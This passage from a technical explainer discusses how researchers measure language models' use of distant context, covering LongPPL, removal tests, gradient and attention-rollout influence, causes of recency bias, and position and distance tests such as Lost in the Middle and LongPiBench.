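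The 1.42% of tokens that Qiao and colleagues found to depend on distant text are key tokens in this sense, and they are too rare to affect the average much. If a model improved by 2 nats on each of them and stayed the same elsewhere, its average loss would fall by 0.028 nats and its perplexity by less than 3%, but its LongPPL would fall to about a seventh of its original value.

Key tokens are so rare that the measure needs long texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports unstable values, with occasional extreme spikes, for texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, and excludes those texts. If 1.42% of tokens are key tokens, a 32,000-token report has about 450 of them.

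LongPPL is not itself a removal test of the model under evaluation. The reference model needed distant text to predict those tokens, but another model might predict them from memory, or simply because it is better at language. Qiao and colleagues provide evidence of the latter. They trained models of five sizes in 109 configurations and found that a formula with separate terms for size and for the two kinds of training fits the results well:

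log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/S^β + D/L^γ + C

N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables, and S and L are the numbers of training tokens in short and long sequences. LongPPL therefore falls with more training on short sequences, even if L stays the same. Its companion measure, ShortPPL, covers tokens that the reference model predicts better from nearby text alone. If both measures fall, the model may just have become better at language in general. To show that a particular model depends on distant text, a tester still has to remove that text from the model's input.

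Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, describe a case in which perplexity fell sharply but the answers were very poor. They gave Llama-2-7B long lists of unrelated arithmetic problems with their solutions. Beyond the model's 4,096-token window, its perplexity rose above 100. Position interpolation, which compresses the position signals of a long input into the range used in training, reduced perplexity to about 15 in the second half of a 16,384-token list. On the solution tokens, however, it was about 16, which means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 6%, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among ten digits.

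A perplexity of 15 is low only by comparison, since the unmodified model had about 2 within its own window. Each solution also depends only on the problem just before it. The model failed because compressing the position signals had made it less precise over short distances. Perplexity on a long input can therefore improve a great deal without the model using any distant text, because the length disrupts its local predictions less.

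### Redundant and complementary evidence

Redundant chapters affect Bouke's two measures differently. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 if the input includes chapter 2, chapter 27 or both, and 0.05 if it includes neither. Removing either chapter alone causes no drop, but removing both lowers the log-probability by ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9 nats. Bouke uses both measures because the leave-one-chunk-out drop misses this dependence, which the whole-context gap detects.

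The reverse happens when an answer needs several facts together. Working out who could have dug up the money requires chapters 2, 9 and 16. If removing any one of them lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.05, its log probability drops by 2.9 nats. The three drops add up to 8.7 nats, but removing all three chapters together also lowers the log probability by 2.9 nats. So a tester can't add up the drops and turn them into percentages of credit.

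Testing combinations solves this in principle. Thirty chapters form 435 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but over a billion subsets. ContextCite, one of the methods Bouke uses for comparison, deletes random combinations and fits a linear model to estimate how much each passage contributes. Because a linear model adds these contributions together, it can only approximate the effect of redundant or complementary evidence.

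Fathi avoided the problem by removing every copy of the evidence at once. The study trained small transformers on melodies, with each token representing the highest note sounding in a short time step. In the Nottingham collection of folk tunes, 71% of the tested notes came after a 16-token passage that had also occurred within the previous 320 tokens. Fathi overwrote every earlier occurrence of that passage and the note that followed it. The loss on the affected notes rose from 0.19 to 1.06 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). Overwriting the same number of equally long passages elsewhere left the loss at 0.19 bits.

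The second edit is a matched control that disturbs the input as much as the first but leaves the evidence in place, so the disturbance can't explain the rise. For the novel, the control could delete another chapter as long as chapter 2 and about as far back. The melodies are an unusually clear case because the software that produced them writes out repeated sections note for note.

### Inputs the model was never trained on

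A model with a long window may do badly on a shortened input because information is missing, but also because it saw few such inputs in training. To separate these two causes, Fathi compared a model trained with 336 tokens of history with models trained on less. The table gives the loss in bits per token on O'Neill's, a collection of Irish tunes.

| History available | 336-token model, older notes cut | 336-token model, older notes replaced | Model trained with that much history |
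|---|---|---|---|
| 336 tokens | 0.497 (nothing cut) | 0.497 (nothing replaced) | 0.497 |
| 192 tokens | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.791 |
| 96 tokens | 1.460 | 1.491 | 1.160 |

Cutting the history to 96 tokens raised the long-history model's loss by 0.963 bits. A model trained with 96-token histories had a loss 0.663 bits above the long-history model's loss before the cut, so roughly two-thirds of the rise comes from missing information. The other 0.300 bits probably arose because the long-history model was poorly adapted to short inputs. Replacing the older notes with notes from another tune raised the loss slightly more than cutting them, so keeping the length the same did not help.

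On O'Neill's, the long-history model did worse at every shorter length than models trained at that length, but the Nottingham results were mixed. With 96 tokens of history on Nottingham, the long-history model had a loss of 1.008 bits, while models trained at that length averaged 1.274 because some of them had never learned to copy repeated passages. A model trained at the shorter length is therefore a useful comparison only if its training succeeded. Few testers could make this comparison for a large language model, because they would have to train another one.

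The same cut had little effect on piano performances, where exact repeats are rare. Limiting the long-history model to 96 tokens raised its loss from 2.985 to 3.016 bits. The model relied heavily on distant notes in folk tunes but barely used them in piano music, so a test on only one kind of music would have been misleading about the other. Removal tests on government reports or web pages have the same limitation, and they may reveal little about how a model handles a question about Jonas.

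### Influence without correct use

If removing text lowers the answer's probability, that text affected the prediction, but the effect may not come from the relevant fact. Chapter 2 might make "mill" more likely because it repeatedly mentions flour and a waterwheel. Removing the chapter would then lower the answer's probability even if the model had not used the sentence about the burial. A wrong answer can also depend on distant text. If the model answers "in the well" because of a well in chapter 5, deleting that chapter makes that answer much less likely.

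Bouke's results give some idea of how often influence and support diverge. In RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, people marked the passages that the sources did not support. Bouke scored each sentence by its whole-context gap with six different models, expecting unsupported sentences to have smaller gaps. When one unsupported and one supported sentence were picked at random, the unsupported one had the smaller gap in 72–75% of pairs, depending on the scoring model. In the other 25–28%, the unsupported sentence depended on the sources at least as much as the supported one.

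Changing a fact is more informative than deleting it, because the tester can predict what the new answer should be. Fathi replaced the note after each earlier occurrence of a passage with a different note. On the Nottingham tunes, the 336-token model's average probability for the substitute rose from 0.3% to 62%, so the model was copying that particular note. A tester can do the same with a question that depends on one fact, for example by changing "mill" to "well" in chapter 2. If the answer depends on several facts, the tester can change one and work out the new answer, for example by moving the date of the fire so that a different character could have dug up the money. A tester can also alter an early step in a model's written reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes with it.

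## Tracing influence through the network, and where recency bias comes from

Researchers can trace each token's influence through the layers without deleting any text if they have access to the model's weights. On ordinary text, tokens near the two ends of the input usually affect the prediction more than those in the middle. These measurements also show that attention weights alone are a poor guide to influence, partly because information from distant text can reach the answer through nearby positions. The stronger influence of the two ends comes partly from the network's design, in which one component favours early tokens and several others favour recent ones.

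### Gradient influence

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each number in eⱼ, the vector for token j before the first layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues take as the output the probability P of the token y that the model considers most likely to come next, and use the gradient's length as the token's score:

gⱼ = ‖∂P(y) / ∂eⱼ‖

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) defines a family of such scores. A token's score is proportional to the largest change in the output that shifting the token by a fixed, tiny amount could cause. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights, gives the scores of all tokens at once.

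To get a profile over positions, Herasimchyk and colleagues average the scores at each position over many texts and divide by the total:

q(j) = average gⱼ / Σₖ average gₖ

The profile sums to one, as attention weights do, so a tester could also calculate the share of gradient influence that comes from the last third of the input. But the gradient reflects more than attention weights. It also depends on the size of the vectors, the transformations in every layer and all the routes through intermediate positions.

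### A three-token example

Suppose an input has only three tokens. Token 1 comes from chapter 2 of the novel, token 2 from chapter 28, and token 3 ends the question. The model has two layers with one head each, and position 1 can attend only to itself. The other attention weights are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
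| Layer 2, position 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In both layers, the final position gives 90% of its attention to positions 2 and 3, so it seems to depend almost entirely on nearby text. By the second layer, however, 80% of the vector at position 2 comes from token 1. Adding up the routes from token 1 to the final position gives:

0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61

So 61% of what the final position holds comes from chapter 2, mostly by way of position 2. Token 2 supplies 15% and token 3 supplies 24%. A large share of attention on the last third, like the one Gao and colleagues measured, may therefore carry a good deal of information from distant text.

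### Attention rollout and the residual path

Multiplying attention weights through the layers in this way is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. The example leaves out the residual connection: each layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at a position, instead of replacing it. Rollout can include this by taking a fraction λ from attention and the rest from the existing vector:

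R = (1 − λ) · I + λ · A

Here A is the table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was. Abnar and Zuidema set λ to ½ in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it separately for each layer, from the lengths of the vectors before and after attention adds its output:

λ = (‖new vector‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old vector‖) / (2 · ‖new vector‖)

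If the old vector has length 10, the attention output has length 3 and their sum has length 11, λ is 4/22, or 0.18. In the three-token example, the same attention weights lead to very different results depending on λ:

| λ in both layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention only) | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the three versions of rollout with the gradient profiles of ten open models, using Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. Five of the models use rotary position encoding and five use ALiBi, two ways of representing word order, explained below.

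| | Attention only | λ fixed at ½ | λ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary models | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |
| ALiBi models | 0.45–0.82 | 0.15–0.49 | 0.07–0.16 |

In the rotary models, attention-only rollout misplaced influence by an average of about 1,400 to 1,600 tokens, and the adaptive version by about 80 to 250. Measuring λ helped less in some of the ALiBi models. In BLOOM-7B, for example, the distance was 0.14 with measured λ and 0.15 with λ set to ½.

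The three versions differ only in λ, and for the rotary models all three account for both the weights and the vectors that attention moves. The large error of the attention-only version therefore comes from ignoring the residual connection. That version puts most of the influence near the first token, so its distance from the gradient profile shows roughly where the measured influence is centred. In the rotary models, the centre is two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the input, compared with halfway for an even profile.

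We therefore can't infer influence from attention weights without knowing how much of the previous layer's output each layer keeps. Two models could have the same last-third share but depend on nearby text to very different degrees. However, the test does not show that adaptive rollout could trace the answer about Jonas to chapter 2, because it compares averages over many texts, and a single important sentence would barely change those averages.

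Herasimchyk and colleagues also checked the gradient results by setting one token's vector to zero at a time, in inputs of 256 tokens, and measuring the change in the predicted token's score. The resulting profiles differed from the gradient profiles by only 0.06 on average, so the general pattern does not depend on using tiny changes, as gradients do.

### Influence layer by layer

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures influence inside the network with layer conductance. The method gradually changes the input from all-zero token vectors to the real ones and adds up how much of the resulting change in the next token's score passes through each position at a given layer.

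They moved a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared in all ten positions. Differences between positions therefore can't come from the particular words. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B on eight texts, plus one story with its words shuffled. Each layer's profile was nearly the same for every text, including the shuffled one, with correlations above 0.99.

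Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles reflect the model and not the text. Correlation is a weak test of this, because profiles with the same tall peak at the last word will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere. Shuffling the test text also can't undo what a model learned from ordinary text in training, where nearby words are usually the most useful. The stable profiles could therefore come from training as well as from the network's design.

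In early layers, the last two of the ten words had about 30–40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. Their share rose with depth until the final layer put nearly all of it on the last word. This happens because the model reads its prediction from the final position, so any useful information, including information from distant text, must be there by the last layer. In the three-token example, position 3 would have all the importance after layer 2, even though 61% of its content came from token 1. The early layers are therefore a better guide to how much the model depends on nearby words.

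With 50-word windows on two of the stories, the pattern was similar, with a deeper dip in the middle. But 50 words is only about a paragraph of the novel. Longer windows take a lot of computation because the method needs a forward and a backward pass for every window and every layer.

### The causal mask

The causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so every position can draw on the first token, but only the final position can draw on the last one. Suppose the input has three tokens, each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, and there is no residual connection. The first token's share of the final position is then 33% after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. It grows because the later positions keep taking in the first token, while the first position can't take in anything from them.

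The MIT analysis *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens more generally. In an attention-only network whose weights are limited in size, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The proof relies on softmax never giving an available token a weight of exactly zero. Limiting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

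They also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured earlier items more, whichever position encoding they used. Accuracy was higher at both ends than in the middle only when the networks had position encodings and the training lists put the answers at the two ends. The experiments support the conclusion that the mask biases models towards the beginning, and that the preference for the end must have other causes. This is narrower than the claim in MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, which reports that the team discovered the mechanism behind models' neglect of the middle.

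### Residual connections

One of those causes is the residual connection, which keeps information at its current position. We can picture rollout as a random walk that starts at the final position in the last layer and moves down through the layers. At each layer, the walk stays at its current position with probability 1 − λ or follows an attention weight with probability λ. A token's share is the probability that the walk ends at that token. In a 32-layer model with λ at 0.18 in every layer, the walk follows attention about six times on average, so it is much more likely to end near the final position.

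Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of attention in six trained models, without retraining them. Multiplying attention's output by 0.8 in every layer makes the residual connection relatively stronger. In 256-token inputs, this raised the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.3 percentage points in both Qwen3-8B and BLOOM-7B. Rollout predicted larger rises, of 7.0 and 8.4 points. Across the six models, with attention either weakened or strengthened, rollout correctly predicted the direction of all 24 changes at the start and end of the input, though four were too small to distinguish from zero.

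They also extend the MIT result to networks with residual connections. With unlimited layers, the first token still takes over if the values of λ add up to infinity, as they do for any fixed λ above zero. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how much influence the last third of a particular input has.

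Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that residual connections let each token keep its own content for longer, so the vectors at all positions become similar more slowly. Removing these connections would therefore not be a sensible cure for recency bias.

### Position encodings

Position encodings tell the model where tokens are, and the common kinds can make attention decline with distance. ALiBi does so explicitly, by subtracting a penalty of m for each token of distance from the attention score. As *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) explains, softmax turns this linear penalty into exponential decay:

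weight at distance d ∝ exp(score − m · d)

If m is 0.01, the penalty reduces the weight of a token 100 positions back, relative to the current token, to 37% of what it would otherwise be. At 1,000 positions back, the penalty reduces it to less than 0.005%.

Stacking layers partly offsets this decay, because distant information can travel in several shorter steps. Wu and colleagues calculate that after t layers of attention without residual connections, influence is greatest at a distance of about:

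d* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With 32 layers, the peak is about 3,000 tokens from the end of the input if m is 0.01, but only about 300 if m is 0.1. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end, and more layers move it towards the beginning.

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score then depends on the angle between two vectors, and therefore on the distance between them. Different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest part, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction before rotation, attention falls off roughly as exp(−c · d² · θ²), where d is the distance in tokens and θ is the rotation per token. This decay is much gentler than ALiBi's, because a distance of 1,000 tokens adds a rotation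 of only 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, between the vectors. The result requires the whole input to span less than half a turn, which at this speed is about 31,000 tokens, or a quarter of the novel.

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, changed the position numbers that go into the rotary encoding without changing the model's weights. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question and 100 passages, about 16,000 tokens, with the answer in one passage. Accuracy was 27.5% when that passage came first and 44.5% when it came last. After they added 10,000 to the position numbers in the second half of the input, accuracy was between 50% and 53% wherever the passage was.

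Position encoding therefore contributed to this model's recency bias, but simple decay doesn't explain how. The change increased the encoded distance between the early passages and the question, so decay alone should have made those passages harder to use. The same change made little difference to Qwen-2.5-14B, which had done about equally well with the passage first or last.

Recency bias can also arise in models with no position encoding. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) attributes it to layer normalisation, the step that rescales a position's vector to a standard size. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model this step separately, but their predictions still match the gradients closely.

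Whether a model favours both ends of its input over the middle depends on the attention patterns it has learned and on how much each layer retains. The mask and the residual connections don't guarantee this pattern, even together. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show mathematically that neither is enough on its own to force a U-shaped profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that has both, and the middle token gets 84% of the influence.

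### Models whose memory decays

Recency bias has a more direct cause in state-space models such as Mamba. They read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size, multiplying its old contents by numbers between 0 and 1 before adding the new token. If the largest multiplier is 0.999, at most 37% of a token's original contribution remains after 1,000 tokens, and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

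Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that gradient influence in a layer of this kind falls exponentially with distance. They found the same decline in Mamba models of several sizes, before and during training. Because the decline exists before training, the short-range patterns of ordinary text can't fully explain it.

They also trained models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, but adding it to the first 32 lowered it only to 66%. A transformer was more sensitive to noise in the first 32 pixels, which lowered its accuracy from 58% to 45%, than to noise in the last 32, which lowered it to 54%. Wang and colleagues propose fixing one multiplier at 1, so that part of the memory never fades, and another at 0 to limit blending.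 This improved recall of distant items.

Many newer models combine layers like these with full-attention layers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* tested such hybrids with up to about 200 million parameters. Limiting the memory-based layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens hardly changed LongPPL, but limiting the full-attention layers raised it sharply, so the full-attention layers were carrying nearly all the distant information.

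Some of the hybrids used sliding-window layers instead, which attend only to the nearest tokens. The full-attention layers learned to retrieve distant information later in training with a window of 2,048 tokens than with a window of 128, probably because the larger window held enough text to predict most words, so training did less to make the full-attention layers use text further back. The difference shrank with more training.

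### Using gradients on long inputs

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of changing "mill" to "well". The gradient also shrinks when the model is confident. If the probability of "under the mill" is 0.99, a small change in the model's internal scores moves that probability about 25 times less than if it were 0.5. When chapters 2 and 27 both point to the mill, the gradients for both may be tiny even though the model needs at least one of them.

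Gradients can also be noisy. *TracLLM* (2025), a study of tracing answers back to passages in long inputs, found that adding up the gradient sizes of the tokens in each passage worked less well than its own method. Averaging over thousands of texts removes much of this noise, but a tester checking whether one answer came from chapter 2 of a novel has only one text and one question to work with.

Memory is also an obstacle, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, storing just one vector per layer for each of 100,000 tokens takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and each layer produces several such vectors. Recomputing them when needed saves memory but takes more time.

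Published profiles therefore cover much shorter inputs. Herasimchyk and colleagues included a model with 176 billion parameters, but their longest inputs were 2,048 tokens, about half a chapter of the novel. Most of their other models, and all the models Rahimi and colleagues tested, have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

When a model writes out its reasoning, gradients also miss the prompt's indirect influence on the answer through that reasoning. If the model uses chapter 2 to write the note "Jonas hid the money under the mill" and then answers from the note, the usual calculation treats the note as fixed text and ignores where it came from. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence on each word the model writes back through its earlier words to the prompt. Suppose 5% of the influence on the answer comes directly from chapter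 2 and 70% from the note, and 60% of the influence on the note comes from chapter 2. Chapter 2's total share is then 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 47%, compared with 5% when only direct influence is counted.

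## Moving the evidence: accuracy by position and distance

Position tests move the same evidence to different places in the input. Models often answer more accurately when the evidence is near either end than when it is in the middle. This pattern changes as the input fills the context window, and the wording of the question and the spacing between facts can affect accuracy as much as position does. Position tests also work on much longer inputs than the gradient studies used.

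### Running the test

A tester could test the effect of position by moving the paragraph in which Jonas buries the money to chapter 1 of the novel, then chapter 5, and so on up to chapter 30, asking the same question each time. The length and the evidence also stay the same, so a change in accuracy should come from the move. One question gives only a right or wrong answer at each position, so the tester needs many questions. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so small differences between positions could be due to chance.

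Moving a paragraph in a novel can also damage the story, because later chapters may refer back to the events it describes. Most testers therefore build inputs from separate pieces that make sense in any order, such as encyclopedia passages or rows of a table. This gives them more control, but the inputs are less like a real book.

### The U-shaped curve

*Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, reports the best-known position test, which they ran on 2023 models. They gave each model a question that someone had typed into Google and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer.

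Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored more than 20 percentage points lower at its worst position than at its best. At its worst, it scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages. Given only the passage containing the answer, it scored 88.3%. A version with a window of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000 did no better on inputs that fit in both windows.

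The Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the evidence was at the start or end of the input than in the middle, but the 7-billion-parameter model had this advantage only at the end. Liu and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training wasn't the cause.

### What else can shape the curve

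GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions from memory, and memory makes a curve flatter. Let m be the share of questions that a model can answer from memory and u(p) the chance that it uses a passage at position p. If the passages never mislead the model, then:

accuracy at p = m + (1 − m) · u(p)

If the model can answer 56% of the questions from memory (m = 0.56), and the rate at which it uses the passage (u) falls from 0.9 at the end of the input to 0.5 in the middle, accuracy falls only from 96% to 78%. A 40-point drop in use of the passage therefore appears as an 18-point drop in accuracy. The formula is too simple for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose worst score was below its score from memory, so the passages must sometimes have made it miss questions it could answer without them.

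Liu and colleagues also ran a test that models could not answer using knowledge from training. The input was a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared in the list, but the task may be too easy to reveal a position bias that would affect harder questions.

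GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger window did much worse, scoring 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs. When the testers put the question before the list as well as after it, the model got every answer right. Because of the causal mask, a question placed only at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. Much of the position effect in this task therefore depended on where the question was. But repeating the question hardly changed the results for the Wikipedia passages, so its placement does not explain the U-shaped curve in general.

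Distractors can also affect how accuracy varies with position. If chapter 28 of the novel contained a rumour about money in a well, the rumour might mislead a model more when the real evidence was in some chapters than in others. Liu and colleagues first listed the distracting passages from most to least relevant, which could have had a similar effect. They repeated the test with the distractors in random order and found the same trends.

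A benchmark may not reveal a position effect if it leaves the evidence in its usual place. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* reports that relevant passages tend to come early in the documents of several widely used search collections. When the researchers built a test with the relevant passages beyond the first 512 tokens, many long-context ranking models did no better than a random baseline.

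### Length relative to the window

Studies after 2023 disagreed about whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as the evidence moves through the input. Those with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens tended to find the curve, while a study with inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shape depends on how much of the context window the input fills, which could explain the disagreement. They used six open models with windows of 8K, 32K or 128K tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed the evidence at the start, in the middle or at the end, and filled the rest of the input with irrelevant text.

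The questions come from four sets of 100 small puzzles. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian. A matching retrieval question asks only whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the text states directly. The people are invented, so a model cannot know the answer from training.

Veseli and colleagues compare each end with the middle:

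primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

If both are positive, the curve is a U, and their sum measures its depth. On average, the U was strongest in inputs that filled up to half of the window. It was deepest at about 25% of the window for reasoning and 38% for retrieval. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to or below accuracy in the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about evidence at the end and worst about evidence at the start.

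The trend was similar in models with very different windows. Half a window is about 4,000 tokens for Llama-3-70B and 64,000 for Llama-3.1-70B, a later model of the same size, so distance in tokens alone can't explain the change. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may show a stronger U in shorter inputs because they train mostly on short sequences, but did not test this.

The novel would fill more than 90% of a 128K window, putting chapter 2 in one of the positions where accuracy is lowest. If the same pattern held in a million-token window, which the novel would leave mostly empty, a model would do well on chapter 2 and worse on chapter 15. This is a large extrapolation because none of the six models had a window longer than 128K.

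Three positions are also too few to show whether accuracy falls steadily from the end of the input to the start or drops suddenly somewhere in between. However, the pattern isn't limited to puzzles. Veseli and colleagues found similar trends with 100 factual questions and real Wikipedia pages. They chose questions that a set of models could answer with the right page but not without it.

### How retrieval affects reasoning

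Veseli and colleagues used the matched questions to check whether reasoning suffers at the same positions because the model has failed to find the facts. Depending on the model, reasoning accuracy was 72–82% when the model had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, but only 35–52% when it had not.

These two rates are enough to turn a position effect in retrieval into one in reasoning. For example, suppose reasoning is right 80% of the time after successful retrieval and 40% of the time after failure. If retrieval succeeds for 95% of questions with evidence at the end and 70% with evidence in the middle, reasoning accuracy will be:

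at the end: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 78%

in the middle: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 68%

The 25-point gap in retrieval produces a 10-point gap in reasoning, even though the model reasons equally well at both positions once it has the facts. The measurements broadly fit this account. Reasoning accuracy varied much less with position when the model had answered the retrieval question correctly, and for Mistral-Small-24B it was nearly flat. When the retrieval answer was wrong, reasoning accuracy fell sharply in the middle of the input. Veseli and colleagues conclude that most, though not all, of the position effects in reasoning come from retrieval.

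The design of the questions may exaggerate the link. All of them have yes-or-no answers, and in most of the published examples the two questions in a pair have the same right answer. A model that answered "no" whenever it couldn't find the evidence would usually get both right or both wrong, without retrieving anything or reasoning about it. This default would also help explain why four of the six models scored only 35–42% on reasoning after a retrieval error, when guessing would give about 50%. A test whose paired questions often had opposite answers would distinguish this default from a real dependence on retrieval.

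### The recency gap

A single number can summarise the difference between the two ends of a position curve. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define the recency gap as:

recency gap = average recall in the last quarter − average recall in the first quarter

Recall here is the percentage of questions the model answers with the right value. A positive gap means the model does better with evidence near the question, and a negative gap means it does better with evidence near the start of the input.

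In one experiment, models of about a million parameters were trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768. Each sequence contained four pairs of symbols among filler, and the model had to return the partner of one symbol. At 96 tokens, an ordinary transformer's recall was 10.9 points higher for answers near the start of the input than for answers near the end. At 768 tokens, its recall rose from about 21% for answers in the first tenth of the input to about 42% for answers in the last tenth.

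The preference for the start at 96 tokens is uncertain, because the gap had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across three training runs. The rise at 768 tokens is clearer, but it may have little to do with finding the right pair. The model's average recall at that length was 26%, and picking one of the four values at random would give 25%. A model that always returned the last value would also average 25%, but its recall would climb from almost zero for the earliest answers to nearly 100% for the latest. Even a mild tendency to return the last value would make recall higher for later answers.

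The study also compared an ordinary transformer with one that has a gate on each head's output. A gate lets a head reduce its output when it has nothing useful to add, which should make an attention sink less necessary. These are the results at 768 tokens:

| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Recency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 22.3% | 28.2% | 35.8% | +15.2 |
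| Gated | 35.7% | 25.7% | 29.8% | 35.9% | +0.2 |

The gated model's recency gap is almost zero, but its recall is 10 points lower in the second quarter than in the first. A U-shaped curve can have the same recency gap as a flat one, so testers need to report the whole curve.

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the size of the attention sink does not predict how accuracy varies with position. The gated model gave slightly less attention to the first token, and they report that its accuracy rose more steeply than the other model's, from about 22% in the first tenth of the input to 50% in the last. The 22% is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives 35.7% for the gated model's first quarter. With only two usable models and conflicting figures for one of them, the comparison can't establish whether sinks and position effects are related.

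Another of their experiments gives better evidence that an attention sink need not affect overall recall. When they trained the ordinary model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while recall stayed at about a third.

### Distance between several facts

Many questions require more than one passage to answer, and accuracy may then depend on the distance between the passages as well as their position. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, LongPiBench, that tests the two separately. Each question has about ten relevant pieces of information. One version of the test keeps the pieces together and moves the group through 16 positions. The other increases the space between the pieces in 16 steps, from adjacent to spread evenly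 over the whole input.

They ran the tests on inputs of about 32,000 tokens. One task was to list every row of a table that matched a given country, with the score being the percentage of matching rows that the model found:

| Model | Rows together, range over 16 positions | Rows adjacent | About 240 tokens apart | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 99.5–100 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
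| GPT-4o-mini | 96–100 | 100 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.5–100 | 100 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45–99.5 | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model, found almost every row wherever the group was, but missed about one in six when the rows were spread evenly. Moving the group alone would not have revealed this difficulty in using the whole input. Larger Qwen models were much less sensitive to the group's position than smaller ones, but they still found far fewer rows when the rows were apart than when they were together.

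Most of the loss came from separating the rows at all. GPT-4o-mini lost 15.5 points when the gap between rows went from zero to about 240 tokens, and only another 4.5 when it grew to about 3,600. A likely reason is that a model can find ten adjacent rows with one search and copy them as a block, but has to search for separated rows one by one. Gemini's accuracy fell more gradually, to 81% at a spacing of about 700 tokens, and then stayed between 74% and 85%.

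The effect of spacing was less regular in a programming task, where the models had to find and use the right entries in long documentation. GPT-4o-mini scored from 42% to 69% at different spacings, with no steady decline. Tian and colleagues wrote only 15–20 original examples for each task, so some of this variation may be noise.

In these tests, the question appeared both before and after the material. When Tian and colleagues put it only at the end, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B did much worse on the table task. Models may therefore score lower than this in the usual arrangement, where the question comes only after a long document.

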